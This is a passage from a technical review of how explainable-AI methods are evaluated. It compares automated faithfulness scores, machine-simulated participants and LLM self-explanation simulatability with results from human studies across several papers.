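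## Do automated scores predict how explanations work for people?

Researchers often report automated scores alone because a program can score thousands of explanations in the time it takes to recruit one participant. That would be enough if explanations with better scores also worked better for people. Teams that measured the same explanations with automated scores and with people between 2019 and 2026 mostly found weak relationships or none, but some of their experiments had little chance of finding a strong one.

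### Eight versions of SHAP

SHAP has to put something in place of the features it leaves out, and the choice affects the attributions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of doing this, using two kinds of model and five datasets, including loan applications and card payments. Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases in total. They saw the model's risk score for each case. Most cases also came with an explanation, which was a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions and short comments such as "Age value of 70 is high". The rest had no explanation, for comparison. Participants decided whether each case was risky, said how confident they were, and rated any explanation as clear or confusing.

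The table shows two automated scores for each version, then odds ratios for three results from people. An odds ratio above 1 for clarity means that people were more likely to call that version clear than the average version. The odds ratios for confidence and accuracy compare each version with cases that had no explanation.

| What replaces a missing feature | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
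|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.88 | **0.11** | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| The feature's average | 0.83 | 0.19 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| A random value from its range | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Values from one other case | 0.75 | 0.16 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Values from several unrelated cases | 0.75 | 0.16 | **1.52** | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.77 | 0.16 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
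| Values from an altered copy with a different output | 0.77 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Values from cases with outputs in a chosen range | **0.95** | 0.18 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

If people called 70 per cent of all explanations clear, an odds ratio of 0.68 would correspond to 61 per cent, and one of 1.52 to 78 per cent.

People found the version with the best insertion score less clear than most others, and the version with the best deletion score the least clear of all. The clearest version tied for the worst insertion score. The averages in the table give a rank correlation of about −0.67 between insertion score and clarity. With only eight versions, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The results make a strong positive relationship unlikely, but they don't establish that explanations with better scores are more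 confusing.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also checked whether an individual explanation's scores predicted how people responded to it, after allowing for the difficulty of the case. None of the standard scores was positively associated with clarity or confidence. People were less confident when the attributions were concentrated on a few features, although researchers often assume such explanations are easier to understand.

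One possible reason is that people saw only part of what the program scored. Insertion and deletion scores depend on the ranking of all the features (the fraud dataset had 54), but the bar chart showed only four. Two explanations with the same top four features could look almost identical and get different scores. The chart also showed four bars even when the attributions were concentrated on fewer features, so nobody could benefit from a shorter explanation.

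The zero version may also have scored well on deletion because of how the test was designed. If the program "removed" features by setting them to zero, the test favored this version, which measures contributions from the same baseline. Zero is often a strange point of comparison for a reader. For example, an attribution for age would describe how a 70-year-old differs from someone aged 0.

No version reliably improved people's decisions, but the study could have missed a useful improvement. The version with the highest odds ratio for accuracy, 1.19, had a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If people made a hypothetical 75 per cent of decisions correctly without explanations, their accuracy with this version could be between 71 and 84 per cent. The paper also reports no meaningful effect on review time, though it estimates that a typical review took 16 per cent longer with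 the zero version than without an explanation.

Several versions clearly raised people's confidence, especially those that used averages, similar cases or altered copies. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Rising confidence without rising accuracy is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that people accepted more of the model's errors. Buçinca and colleagues measured acceptance of errors directly by reporting accuracy separately for cases in which the AI was wrong.

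The results are a less reliable guide to which version of SHAP to use. To make the comparison fair, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate every version's attributions in the same way. The estimated top feature matched that of a slower, more exact calculation 90 per cent of the time for the zero version, but only 53 per cent of the time for the version with altered copies. People may therefore have judged a poor approximation of that version.

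### Ratings of counterfactual explanations

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactual explanations. The explanations concerned models that predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, how overweight a person was, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each participant rated 12 explanations, so each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants judged whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the model's prediction was accurate. The researchers averaged the five answers into an overall rating and compared it with seven automated scores:

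- Sparsity: the number of features that the explanation changes.
- Proximity: the total size of the changes.
- Closeness: the average distance from the altered case to its five nearest neighbours in the training data.
- Diversity: how unrelated the changed features are to one another.
- Oracle score: the probability the model gives to the new output, multiplied by the probability a second model gives to it.
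- Trust score: the distance from the altered case to the nearest training cases with a different output, divided by its distance to the nearest ones with the new output.
- Completeness: how much of the SHAP importance of the top five features belongs to features that the explanation changes.

Only the trust score correlated significantly with the overall rating (r = 0.31), and it accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

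Even the direction of the one significant correlation is uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so a lower number meant a better rating. Liedeker and colleagues interpret higher numbers as better, but do not say that they reversed the scale. If they didn't reverse it, people preferred explanations with lower trust scores.

The correlations differed between datasets. For mushrooms, ratings correlated negatively with sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, they correlated positively with diversity, the trust score and completeness (0.37 to 0.52). For heart disease, no correlation was significant. Opposite correlations partly cancel out when researchers pool the datasets, so a correlation near zero for diversity does not mean that people ignored it. But about two of the 42 correlations in each dataset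 would be significant by chance, so some of these differences may be accidental.

With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.5 or larger. With all 85 explanations combined, that threshold falls to about 0.3. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a score with a weaker correlation would have little practical use. That is reasonable if a researcher wants to replace ratings with the score, but a weakly correlated score could still help to screen out the worst explanations before a test with people.

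The researchers then tested whether combinations of the seven scores could predict the ratings, trying all 127. They measured success by R² on explanations not used to fit the prediction models. The best technique, a random forest, had an average R² of −0.47, which is worse than guessing the average rating every time. Its best R² for predicting satisfaction in the heart-disease data was 0.33, using three scores. These results are only weak evidence that the scores contain no useful information, because each prediction model was fitted to just 20 to 24 explanations. A model can easily fit noise in so few examples, especially with seven scores to choose from.

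The explanations' overall ratings also varied little, so there was little for any score to predict. They averaged 2.10 with a standard deviation of only 0.22, probably in part because one method had generated all the explanations. All 85 explanations were also valid, meaning that the change each one named did change the model's output. Participants never saw an explanation that named an ineffective change, which would have been seriously unfaithful, so the study cannot show whether people would have rated true and false counterfactual explanations differently.

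### Earlier experiments with images

*Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021) tested people and a neural network on the same task. Both classified photographs of angry and happy faces in which only the pixels that an explainer ranked highest were visible. The share of visible pixels rose in steps from 5 to 60 per cent. At each step, 62 people answered "angry", "happy" or "don't know". The network's task was a version of the insertion test.

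The three explainers were plain gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network and divides it among the pixels. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back. People were most accurate with guided backpropagation and least accurate with plain gradients, especially when about 15 per cent of the pixels were visible. The network's results gave no consistent ranking of the three explainers.

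The paper's full title states that the two kinds of measure "are not correlated", but Biessmann and Refiano give no correlation coefficient, and three explainers are too few to estimate one. A bigger problem is that the network classified only 59 per cent of the complete faces correctly, according to a longer account of the experiment, *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019). Of the 114 faces, 69 were happy, so a program that always answered "happy" would have been right 61 per cent of the time. Showing such a network the most important pixels could hardly improve its answers consistently. The lack of a ranking may therefore be due to the network rather than the insertion test.

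The longer account also reports that guided backpropagation tended to make people repeat the network's errors. But participants did not see the network's answer, and there were only two possible emotions, so anyone who misjudged a face that the network had misjudged gave the same wrong answer. People said "I don't know" less often with guided backpropagation, so they had more opportunities to be wrong.

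*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested a more realistic use of explanations. It asked 320 lay people to judge whether a network had labelled a photograph correctly. Some participants saw only the network's label and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, made with Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, that highlighted the parts of the image that supported the label. Another group saw three similar photographs from the training data.

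For photographs of everyday objects and animals, people's judgments were correct 72.4 per cent of the time with the label and confidence alone, 72.6 per cent with Grad-CAM and 76.1 per cent with the similar photographs. For the photographs that the network had labelled correctly, the researchers also compared people's accuracy with three automated scores of how well the heat map matches a box that people have drawn around the object. For Grad-CAM, the correlations were 0.15, 0.21 and 0.22. For the other explainer, and for both explainers on photographs of dog breeds, they were between −0.12 and 0.07.

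These low correlations are evidence against using annotated boxes to predict how useful a heat map will be. They don't show that faithfulness scores fail to predict usefulness, because matching a box tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

The measurements of people's accuracy were also very noisy, because on average only about two participants judged each photograph with each kind of explanation. If 80 per cent of people would judge a photograph correctly, two participants would give it an accuracy of 100 per cent about 64 per cent of the time, 50 per cent about 32 per cent of the time, and 0 per cent the rest of the time. Noise of this size would greatly weaken any real correlation. The analysis also left out all the photographs that the network had labelled wrongly, so the correct judgment was always to accept the label. It therefore could not measure whether a heat map helped people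 notice errors.

### A case of partial agreement

People and a network agreed more in a 2023 experiment, *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues). The researchers hid 95 per cent of each image and asked people whether the visible part matched a label, such as "lighthouse" or "office". In some trials, Grad-CAM selected the visible part. In others, the researchers used XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels. In the rest, they used the eye movements of people in an earlier study, or outlines those people had drawn around the most relevant area.

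The table shows the share of wrong answers in the second of three experiments, which had 24 participants. The wrong labels in this experiment were always similar to the right ones, for example "windmill" for a lighthouse.

| What determined the visible part | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Drawn outlines | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | **15.0%** | 6.0% | 15.0% |
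| XRAI | 7.5% | **16.2%** | 19.4% |

Grad-CAM worked badly for objects because it often showed only the bottom of a lighthouse or windmill. XRAI worked badly for dining rooms and offices because it tended to select a single item with clear edges, such as the seat of a chair or a dark computer screen, whereas Grad-CAM often selected the dishes on a dining table. An experiment with easier wrong labels gave a similar pattern. In the third experiment, 32 people who had taken part in one of the other experiments rated how well each visible part depicted its category. Their ratings were generally lower where people had made more errors earlier.

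When the network classified the same partly hidden images, it too did better with Grad-CAM for indoor scenes and landscapes, and better with XRAI for objects. An evaluator could therefore have used the network's results to predict which explainer would work better for people on each type of image. This would not have worked for the image parts that people had chosen, where human and network performance differed.

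The agreement covers only two explainers, but it suggests one reason why other studies found so little agreement. Averaged over all images, people made errors in 12.0 per cent of trials with Grad-CAM and 14.4 per cent with XRAI, a difference that was not significant. Large differences appeared only when Müller and colleagues separated the types of image. Comparing each explainer's overall average score with people's overall average result can therefore hide such a relationship.

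The ratings matched the errors well, which is unusual because ratings have often failed to reflect people's performance. The participants had just tried to recognise the same images, so they knew from experience which parts were difficult. They also rated how well a picture showed a lighthouse, which people can see for themselves, rather than how well an explanation described a network.

### Agreement with human annotations

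The Explainability-Performance Coefficient (EPC) is an automated score that compares a model's performance using the features an explainer ranks highest with its performance using those ranked lowest. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2026) claims that explainers with higher scores match human judgments more closely.

To calculate the coefficient, the evaluator chooses a percentage k and tests the model twice. In one test, a baseline value replaces the k per cent of features that the explainer ranks lowest. In the other, it replaces the remaining features, which the explainer ranks highest. The coefficient is:

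EPC(k) = (k/100) × [accuracy with the top features − accuracy with the bottom features] / original accuracy

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 90 per cent. It reaches 81 per cent with only the top 20 per cent of features and 54 per cent with only the bottom 80 per cent. The coefficient for k = 80 is then 0.8 × (0.81 − 0.54) / 0.90 = 0.24. It would be 0.8 if the top features preserved the model's full accuracy and the bottom ones gave an accuracy of zero. The evaluator repeats this for many values of k and combines the results into one score, where 1 means that the explainer reached this ideal at every value tested.

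The researchers tested four explainers on a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. For each explainer, they counted how often each word ranked among the top five or bottom five words in a review. They compared these counts with AFINN, a dictionary of English words that people have scored from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive).

| Explainer | EPC score | Correlation with AFINN |
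|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Linear integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Both columns rank the explainers in the same order. But gradient × input and linear integrated gradients are mathematically the same here, so the table compares only three different explainers, and two unrelated measures would rank three explainers in the same order one time in six. The EPC scores of the last two also differ by only 0.01. The researchers also left out words that an explainer seldom ranked near the top or bottom, so each correlation may cover a different set of words.

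No participants saw or used these explanations. The people who compiled the dictionary judged each word in isolation, without seeing any reviews or model, so a high correlation shows that an explanation is plausible, meaning that it picks out words people would expect to matter. The correlation is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the network relies on the same words as people do, which a successful sentiment classifier probably often does.

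The word that integrated gradients ranked highest most consistently was "7", which AFINN treats as neutral. Reviewers probably wrote it as a mark out of ten, which would make it an excellent clue for the network. An explainer that correctly reported the network's use of "7" would agree less with AFINN than one that named "wonderful" instead.

The experiment gives no direct evidence that the explanations are useful either. Nguyen and colleagues found little sign that agreement with human annotations predicts better decisions. Their annotations were boxes around objects rather than scores for words, so the results might differ for text. To find out, Oliva and Lago-Fernández could show people the explanations for the film reviews and test how well those people predict the network's output for new reviews.

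### What a missing correlation shows

Automated scores can be valid even if they don't predict the results of tests with people, because the two may be meant to measure different things. A deletion score is supposed to measure faithfulness, while a clarity rating measures people's impression of an explanation. If a bank's model relies on postcodes, for instance, loan officers might find the faithful explanation less clear than a false one that mentions only debts. An accurate measure of faithfulness would then correlate negatively with clarity ratings.

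Guided backpropagation may be a real example. In the experiment with faces, it helped people most and plain gradients helped least. Adebayo and others had found the reverse ranking in 2018, when they applied the model-randomisation test to other image networks. The gradients changed when they randomised the weights, but the maps from guided backpropagation stayed much the same when they randomised the layers nearest the output, so such maps can reveal little about what those layers have learned. But the maps tend to preserve the outlines in an image, which would help people recognise a smile whatever features the network had used.

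If guided backpropagation has the same fault on the emotion network, an automated score that ranked it below plain gradients would have been correct about faithfulness, even though the ranking contradicted the results with people. Biessmann and Refiano did not run the randomisation test on that network, so this explanation is likely but not established. But it shows why evaluators cannot use people's accuracy at recognising faces to decide whether a faithfulness score is correct.

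People's decisions can be equally insensitive to faithfulness. Nguyen and colleagues gave one group heat maps from a program that highlights the most eye-catching object in a photograph. The program has no access to the network that chose the label, so its heat maps could be faithful to the network only by coincidence. Yet people judged 72.1 per cent of the everyday photographs correctly with them, almost the same as with Grad-CAM. If replacing an explanation with something unrelated to the network makes no difference to people's accuracy, even a perfect measure of faithfulness cannot predict that accuracy.

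A closer relationship between automated scores and people's responses would be more likely in a simulation test, where people predict a model's outputs, because an explanation that misdescribes the model should make this harder. None of the studies here that compared the two used such a test. Their participants judged risks, rated explanations, recognised images or checked labels, and they could do these tasks partly or entirely without understanding the model.

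People respond to things the scores don't measure, but the scores may also be wrong. Müller and colleagues describe a study by Liu and others that measured how faithful several heat maps were to a network. Maps of where people had looked scored higher than the maps from four explainers, although the people were not explaining the network. Perhaps the network relied on the same areas as people and the explainers failed to show it. Or any map that highlights the informative parts of an image may score well, whether or not the network used them. Automated scores also conflict with each other. Liedeker and colleagues cite M4, a benchmark in which common faithfulness scores for attributions correlated only weakly and could rank explainers differently. At most one of two conflicting rankings can match people's ranking.

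Measurement error makes every one of these correlations look weaker than it is. If the automated score is exact but the average ratings are not, the expected correlation is approximately:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between explanations rather than chance differences between raters. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliability is 0.5, a study will typically find a correlation of about 0.35. Liedeker and colleagues report that individual participants agreed little with each other and that even the average ratings were only modestly reliable, so their correlations probably understate the true ones. Correcting for low reliability can't turn a correlation of 0.05 into a strong one unless the ratings are almost pure noise, but it could matter for the trust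 score.

There is still substantial evidence against using automated scores as a substitute for people. Nobody has reliably shown that a good insertion score predicts whether an explainer will help users, and in the comparison of SHAP versions, the version with the best score had below-average clarity ratings. This evidence doesn't refute the narrower claim that an explainer is more faithful. That claim depends on whether the score's baseline values, unnatural inputs and other assumptions are sound, which clarity ratings cannot settle.

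### Explanations of whole models

All of these comparisons used explanations of single decisions, although the test with AFINN combined them into a score for each word across many reviews. The evidence on global explanations is thinner. In the study described by Vilone and Longo, people sometimes found larger models more comprehensible than smaller ones, so model size predicted their judgments poorly. Cesarini and colleagues found higher fidelity for explanations based on words than for those based on rules, and more people trusted their global list of words than their decision tree. This agreement is weak evidence, though, because two unrelated measures would rank two explanations in the same order half the time.

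For a surrogate tree, there is a good reason to expect some relationship. Someone who uses the tree to predict a model's yes-or-no decisions can be wrong because the tree differs from the model or because they misread the tree. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, and F is the surrogate fidelity and a is the share of cases in which people apply the tree correctly, then:

share of correct predictions = F × a + (1 − F) × (1 − a)

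The second term covers cases in which the two mistakes cancel out. Suppose the bank has one tree with two questions and 90 per cent fidelity, and another with twelve questions and 97 per cent fidelity. If people apply both correctly 95 per cent of the time, they predict 86 per cent of the model's decisions with the short tree and 92 per cent with the long one, so the tree with higher fidelity is also more useful. If they apply the long tree correctly only 80 per cent of the time, they predict 78 per cent of decisions with it, and the short tree is more useful despite its lower fidelity.

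These figures are invented, but the bank could measure both quantities. A program can calculate each tree's fidelity, and a small study can measure how often people reach the wrong branch. The bank would need both figures to choose which tree to give its loan officers.

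## Can a machine stand in for the human participants?

Some automated measures copy a test with people but put a program in the participant's place. The program may read an explanation and predict what the model will do, as people do in a simulation test, or it may rate the explanation, as people do in a questionnaire. Researchers can also collect ratings from a few people, fit a formula to those ratings, and use it to score further explanations. Unlike a deletion score, each of these measures predicts how people would respond, so researchers can check it by running the test with people too.

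### Training a student model

In a student-teacher test, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher), and the evaluator checks whether explanations of the teacher help it learn. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compared explainers for a classifier of film reviews in this way:

1. The teacher classifies a set of reviews, and the explainer marks the 10 per cent of words in each review that it considers most important.
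2. One student learns from the reviews and the teacher's outputs alone.
3. Another student learns from the same material plus the marked words. During training, it either has to direct its attention weights to the marked words or has to predict which words are marked.
4. Both students classify new reviews without any explanations. The explainer's score is how much more often the second student matches the teacher than the first.

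A student trained on 1,000 reviews without explanations matched the teacher 91.5 per cent of the time. Adding marks based on the teacher's attention weights raised this to 93.9 per cent, and integrated gradients raised it to 92.6 per cent, while LIME left it almost unchanged at 91.3 per cent.

Withholding explanations in the final step prevents the student from using them to read off the answer. To test this safeguard, Pruthi and colleagues used a trivial explainer that marked the start of every positive review and the stretch just after the start of every negative one. Anyone who saw the marks would know the teacher's output without learning anything about the teacher. The student trained on them matched the teacher 82.8 per cent of the time, well below the student trained without explanations.

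The safeguard worked less well for a smaller student that had to predict the marked words. With 4,000 reviews, this student matched the teacher 71.1 per cent of the time without explanations, 75.8 per cent with randomly marked words and 77.4 per cent with the trivial marks, about the same as with LIME (77.1). The paper does not report the gains from random and trivial marks as statistically significant, but they suggest that predicting marked words can help a student even if the marks mean nothing. An explainer should therefore have to beat random marks as well as no marks.

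An explanation that listed all the teacher's weights would let a student of the same design copy the teacher perfectly, though no person could use it. Pruthi and colleagues therefore allowed only formats that people can read, and used students of several designs. Different students and training methods ranked the explainers similarly but not identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.52. These rankings agreed less with the rankings from comprehensiveness and sufficiency (0.39). LIME came first on both scores but was one of the least useful explainers for the students.

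The researchers also ran the test with people. Thirty online workers each studied 40 reviews that showed the teacher's outputs and had words already marked, then predicted the outputs for 20 new reviews. Their accuracy was 68 per cent with LIME, 69 per cent with attention weights and 75 per cent with random words, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With about ten people per group, the study was too small to detect differences of two or three points like those between the machine students, so it neither confirms nor refutes the machine students' ranking.

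*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points out that Pruthi and colleagues' automated test does not try to reproduce the conditions of a study with people. For example, the machine students learned from thousands of reviews, while the people learned from 40. The paper's own simulated participants receive only the information a person in the study would see. This makes the comparison fairer, but a program may still find patterns in that information that people would miss.

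Checking with people matters more when researchers use the test to improve explanations, not just compare them. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) writes the test as a formula that a program can optimise. In this version, the student also has to produce explanations like the teacher's. Explanations adjusted to raise a machine student's accuracy may come to suit the way machines learn.

### Predicting a language model's answers

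Language models can explain their own answers in words, and another language model can read these explanations. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used this to automate much of the counterfactual simulation test. In one example, they asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It said yes and explained that, for religious reasons, people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to give the same answer about pork belly, but it said pork belly is not hard to find there.

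In the full procedure, a language model first writes several follow-up questions that the explanation seems to bear on. A reader then infers from the explanation how the explained model would answer each one, or decides that the explanation does not settle it. Finally, the explained model answers the questions. Chen and colleagues compute two scores from the questions that the reader could settle:

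- precision = the share of these questions for which the model gives the inferred answer
- generality = 1 − the average similarity between these questions

Suppose a reader can use the explanation to infer the model's answer to six of ten questions, and the model gives the inferred answer to five of those six. Precision is then 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Generality is higher if the six questions cover different subjects than if they all concern pork in Casablanca.

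On yes-or-no questions, with people as the readers, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77 to 84 per cent. Precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, so the measure can detect a seriously misleading explanation. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01 to 0.02). Low agreement between raters cannot account for this, because their plausibility ratings correlated at 0.38 with one another.

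Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4 act as the reader and measured its agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, did the same with GPT-4 Turbo for longer outputs (news summaries and medical suggestions). Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so they split each explanation into small units, such as "include the key event", and checked whether each unit also appeared in the model's output for a new input. The table gives average kappas between pairs of people and between the machine and people.

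| What the reader judged | People with each other | Machine with people |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (Chen and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Which of two replies a model prefers (Chen and colleagues) | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| News summaries (Limpijankit and colleagues) | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Medical suggestions (Limpijankit and colleagues) | 0.74 | 0.65 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, except on medical suggestions, where the models did somewhat worse. But matching people is a low standard when people agree little with each other, as when they judged which reply a model would prefer.

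The figures also cover only one step of the procedure. In the medical task, GPT-4 Turbo split only 57 per cent of the explanations correctly into units, compared with 96 per cent for news. The explanation applied to only 52 of the 90 new medical questions the model wrote. Automating the whole procedure because of the kappa of 0.65 would introduce these errors too.

### Recent results with machine readers

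Precision does not show how much a reader gained from the explanation, because the reader might have predicted the same answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have each machine reader predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it. They divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

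For example, if explanations raise a reader's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, the score is 0.05/0.20, or 25 per cent, which means the reader makes a quarter fewer errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading models at the start of 2026. The models made yes-or-no predictions about people in ordinary datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and judged moral dilemmas. The follow-up to each case was another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Using existing cases avoided the unnatural inputs that artificial changes can produce, such as patients whose details are medically inconsistent.

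Explanations helped the five machine readers predict all 18 models. Accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11 to 37 per cent. But about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

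Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with both machines and people. The explanations came from older models, and the 28 participants saw only those by GPT-4. People correctly predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions 61 per cent of the time without its explanations and 63 per cent with them, a difference of about 14 answers out of 700 that may well be chance. Yet their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

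The machine readers gained far more, about 15 percentage points for the stronger of the two and 31 for the weaker. These averages cover more questions and two other explained models, so they are not directly comparable with the people's results. The machines could also decline to answer for lack of information, whereas people had to guess. Part of the machines' gain may therefore come from answering more often once they had an explanation. Even so, an evaluator who saw only the machines' results would have expected explanations to help people much more than they did.

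On the questions that people had answered, a machine reader made the same yes-or-no prediction as the person only about 60 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues found much better agreement, probably because their annotators had to pass an exam and follow a strict rule for judging whether the explanation logically implied an answer. Hong and Roth's participants guessed as they saw fit. One read that mail carriers do less dangerous work than people in some other jobs and concluded that the model would consider police officers to be in danger. GPT-4 may therefore be a good substitute for trained annotators but not for ordinary users.

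All of these scores also depend on how consistently a model answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that language models can give different answers and explanations for the same input, and that asking for an explanation can make their answers worse. If a model gives its usual answer to each follow-up question 90 per cent of the time, a reader who always predicts that answer will score only 90 per cent on average in a single run. Mayne and colleagues used a single output for each input, so some of the explanations they counted as misleading may have accurately described what the model usually does. Repeating each question several times would separate these explanations from the misleading ones.

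### Does the machine learn about the model or the task?

An explanation can improve a machine's predictions without revealing anything about the model it came from, because it may contain facts about the task that would lead any competent model to the same answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a second paper by Hong and Roth, tests for this by swapping explanations between models. Three language models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages.

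The step-by-step reasoning that a model wrote before its answer (its chain of thought) helped most, raising GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points. Naming the most influential sentence in the passage raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. A justification that the model wrote after answering raised it by 3 to 4 points, and naming the most influential word made almost no difference.

Reasoning from one model, Llama 3, raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 24 points at predicting Llama's own answers and by an average of 18 points at predicting the other two models' answers. So roughly three-quarters of the benefit seems to have come from information about the passages and questions. Some of the benefit may have come from reasoning that nearly gave away the answer. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up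 question was when that office was founded, so GPT-5 mini could easily infer that the model would give no answer.

Mayne and colleagues ran a stricter version of this control, comparing a model's explanation with one by another model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was consistently more helpful, even when the other model was stronger. If the gain had come only from facts about the task, a stronger model's explanation should have been at least as good. The result is therefore evidence that a language model's explanations can contain information about its decisions that an outside model cannot work out from the answers.

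Another control deals with explanations that give away the model's output. As Pruthi and colleagues describe it, a method proposed by Hase and others in 2020 first checks whether an explanation leaks the output, meaning that a program can work out the output from the explanation alone. It then calculates the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and averages the two results. If 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 10 raise it by 2, the ordinary average is about 27 points, but the adjusted score is 16. Pruthi and colleagues object that the method fails when every explanation leaks, and that if only one does not, that one determines half of the score.

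A machine reader's prior knowledge can also make explanations look less useful than they are. On one type of question in Hong and Roth's first study, the stronger machine reader answered 63 per cent correctly without explanations, against 41 per cent for the weaker one, so it had less room to improve. The normalised gain partly corrects for this. But a loan applicant starts with less information about credit models than a large language model does, so she might learn a great deal from an explanation that adds nothing new for the machine.

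No control of this kind can show that people would be able to use the information. Hong and Roth also trained student models on the explanations and compared the results with GPT-5 mini's predictions. The results of the two methods correlated most strongly for step-by-step reasoning, but the correlation was weak or negative for attributions put into words. Each correlation is very uncertain because it was based on only three models and two closely related scores, but the findings suggest that two machine substitutes can give different results about which explanations are useful.

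### Descriptions of neurons and features

Researchers also use machines to test descriptions of a network's internal parts, such as single neurons or sparse autoencoder features, because large models have far too many parts for people to check. A description like "responds to mentions of dogs" is a global explanation of the part it describes.

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the process for GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. GPT-4 read passages together with a neuron's activation on each word or part of a word, and described what the neuron responded to. Then, given only that description and other passages, GPT-4 estimated how active the neuron would be at each point. The score was the correlation between these estimates and the real activations. Human raters who compared descriptions tended to prefer the ones with higher scores. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI,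 a research group, introduced a version that needs less computation, in which the language model only decides whether a passage activates the feature.

The score depends heavily on which passages the evaluator chooses. In an invented example, a feature responds to all animals but most strongly to dogs. Among 1,000 passages, 20 mention dogs, 80 mention other animals and 900 mention neither. A machine reads one of three descriptions and predicts which passages activate the feature. The table shows the expected share of correct predictions for three test samples.

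| Description | The 20 strongest activations | The 20 strongest and 20 inactive passages | 50 random active and 50 inactive passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dogs" (too narrow) | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| "Animals" (correct) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Any text" (too broad) | 100% | 50% | 50% |

If the evaluator uses only the strongest activations, all three descriptions get a perfect score. Adding inactive passages exposes the description that is too broad. The narrow description, "dogs", fails only when the sample also includes weaker activations, where the feature responds to cats and horses. If the evaluator tested on all 1,000 passages, "dogs" would still be right 92 per cent of the time, because most passages mention no animals.

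Real descriptions have similar faults. Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL neurons responded to all inputs that fitted GPT-4's descriptions of them, and to no others. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates. They also intervened on the neurons and found little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concept described. A machine that predicts activations cannot detect this second fault, because a neuron can respond reliably to dogs without affecting what the model writes about them.

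In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues used a program in place of people in a different test. Participants in this test see images that activate part of an image-recognition network strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. The program instead measures how similar the new images are to the example images. Its results correlated well with existing measurements from people, and a new experiment with people confirmed its predictions. The researchers could then score more than 70 million parts of 835 networks.

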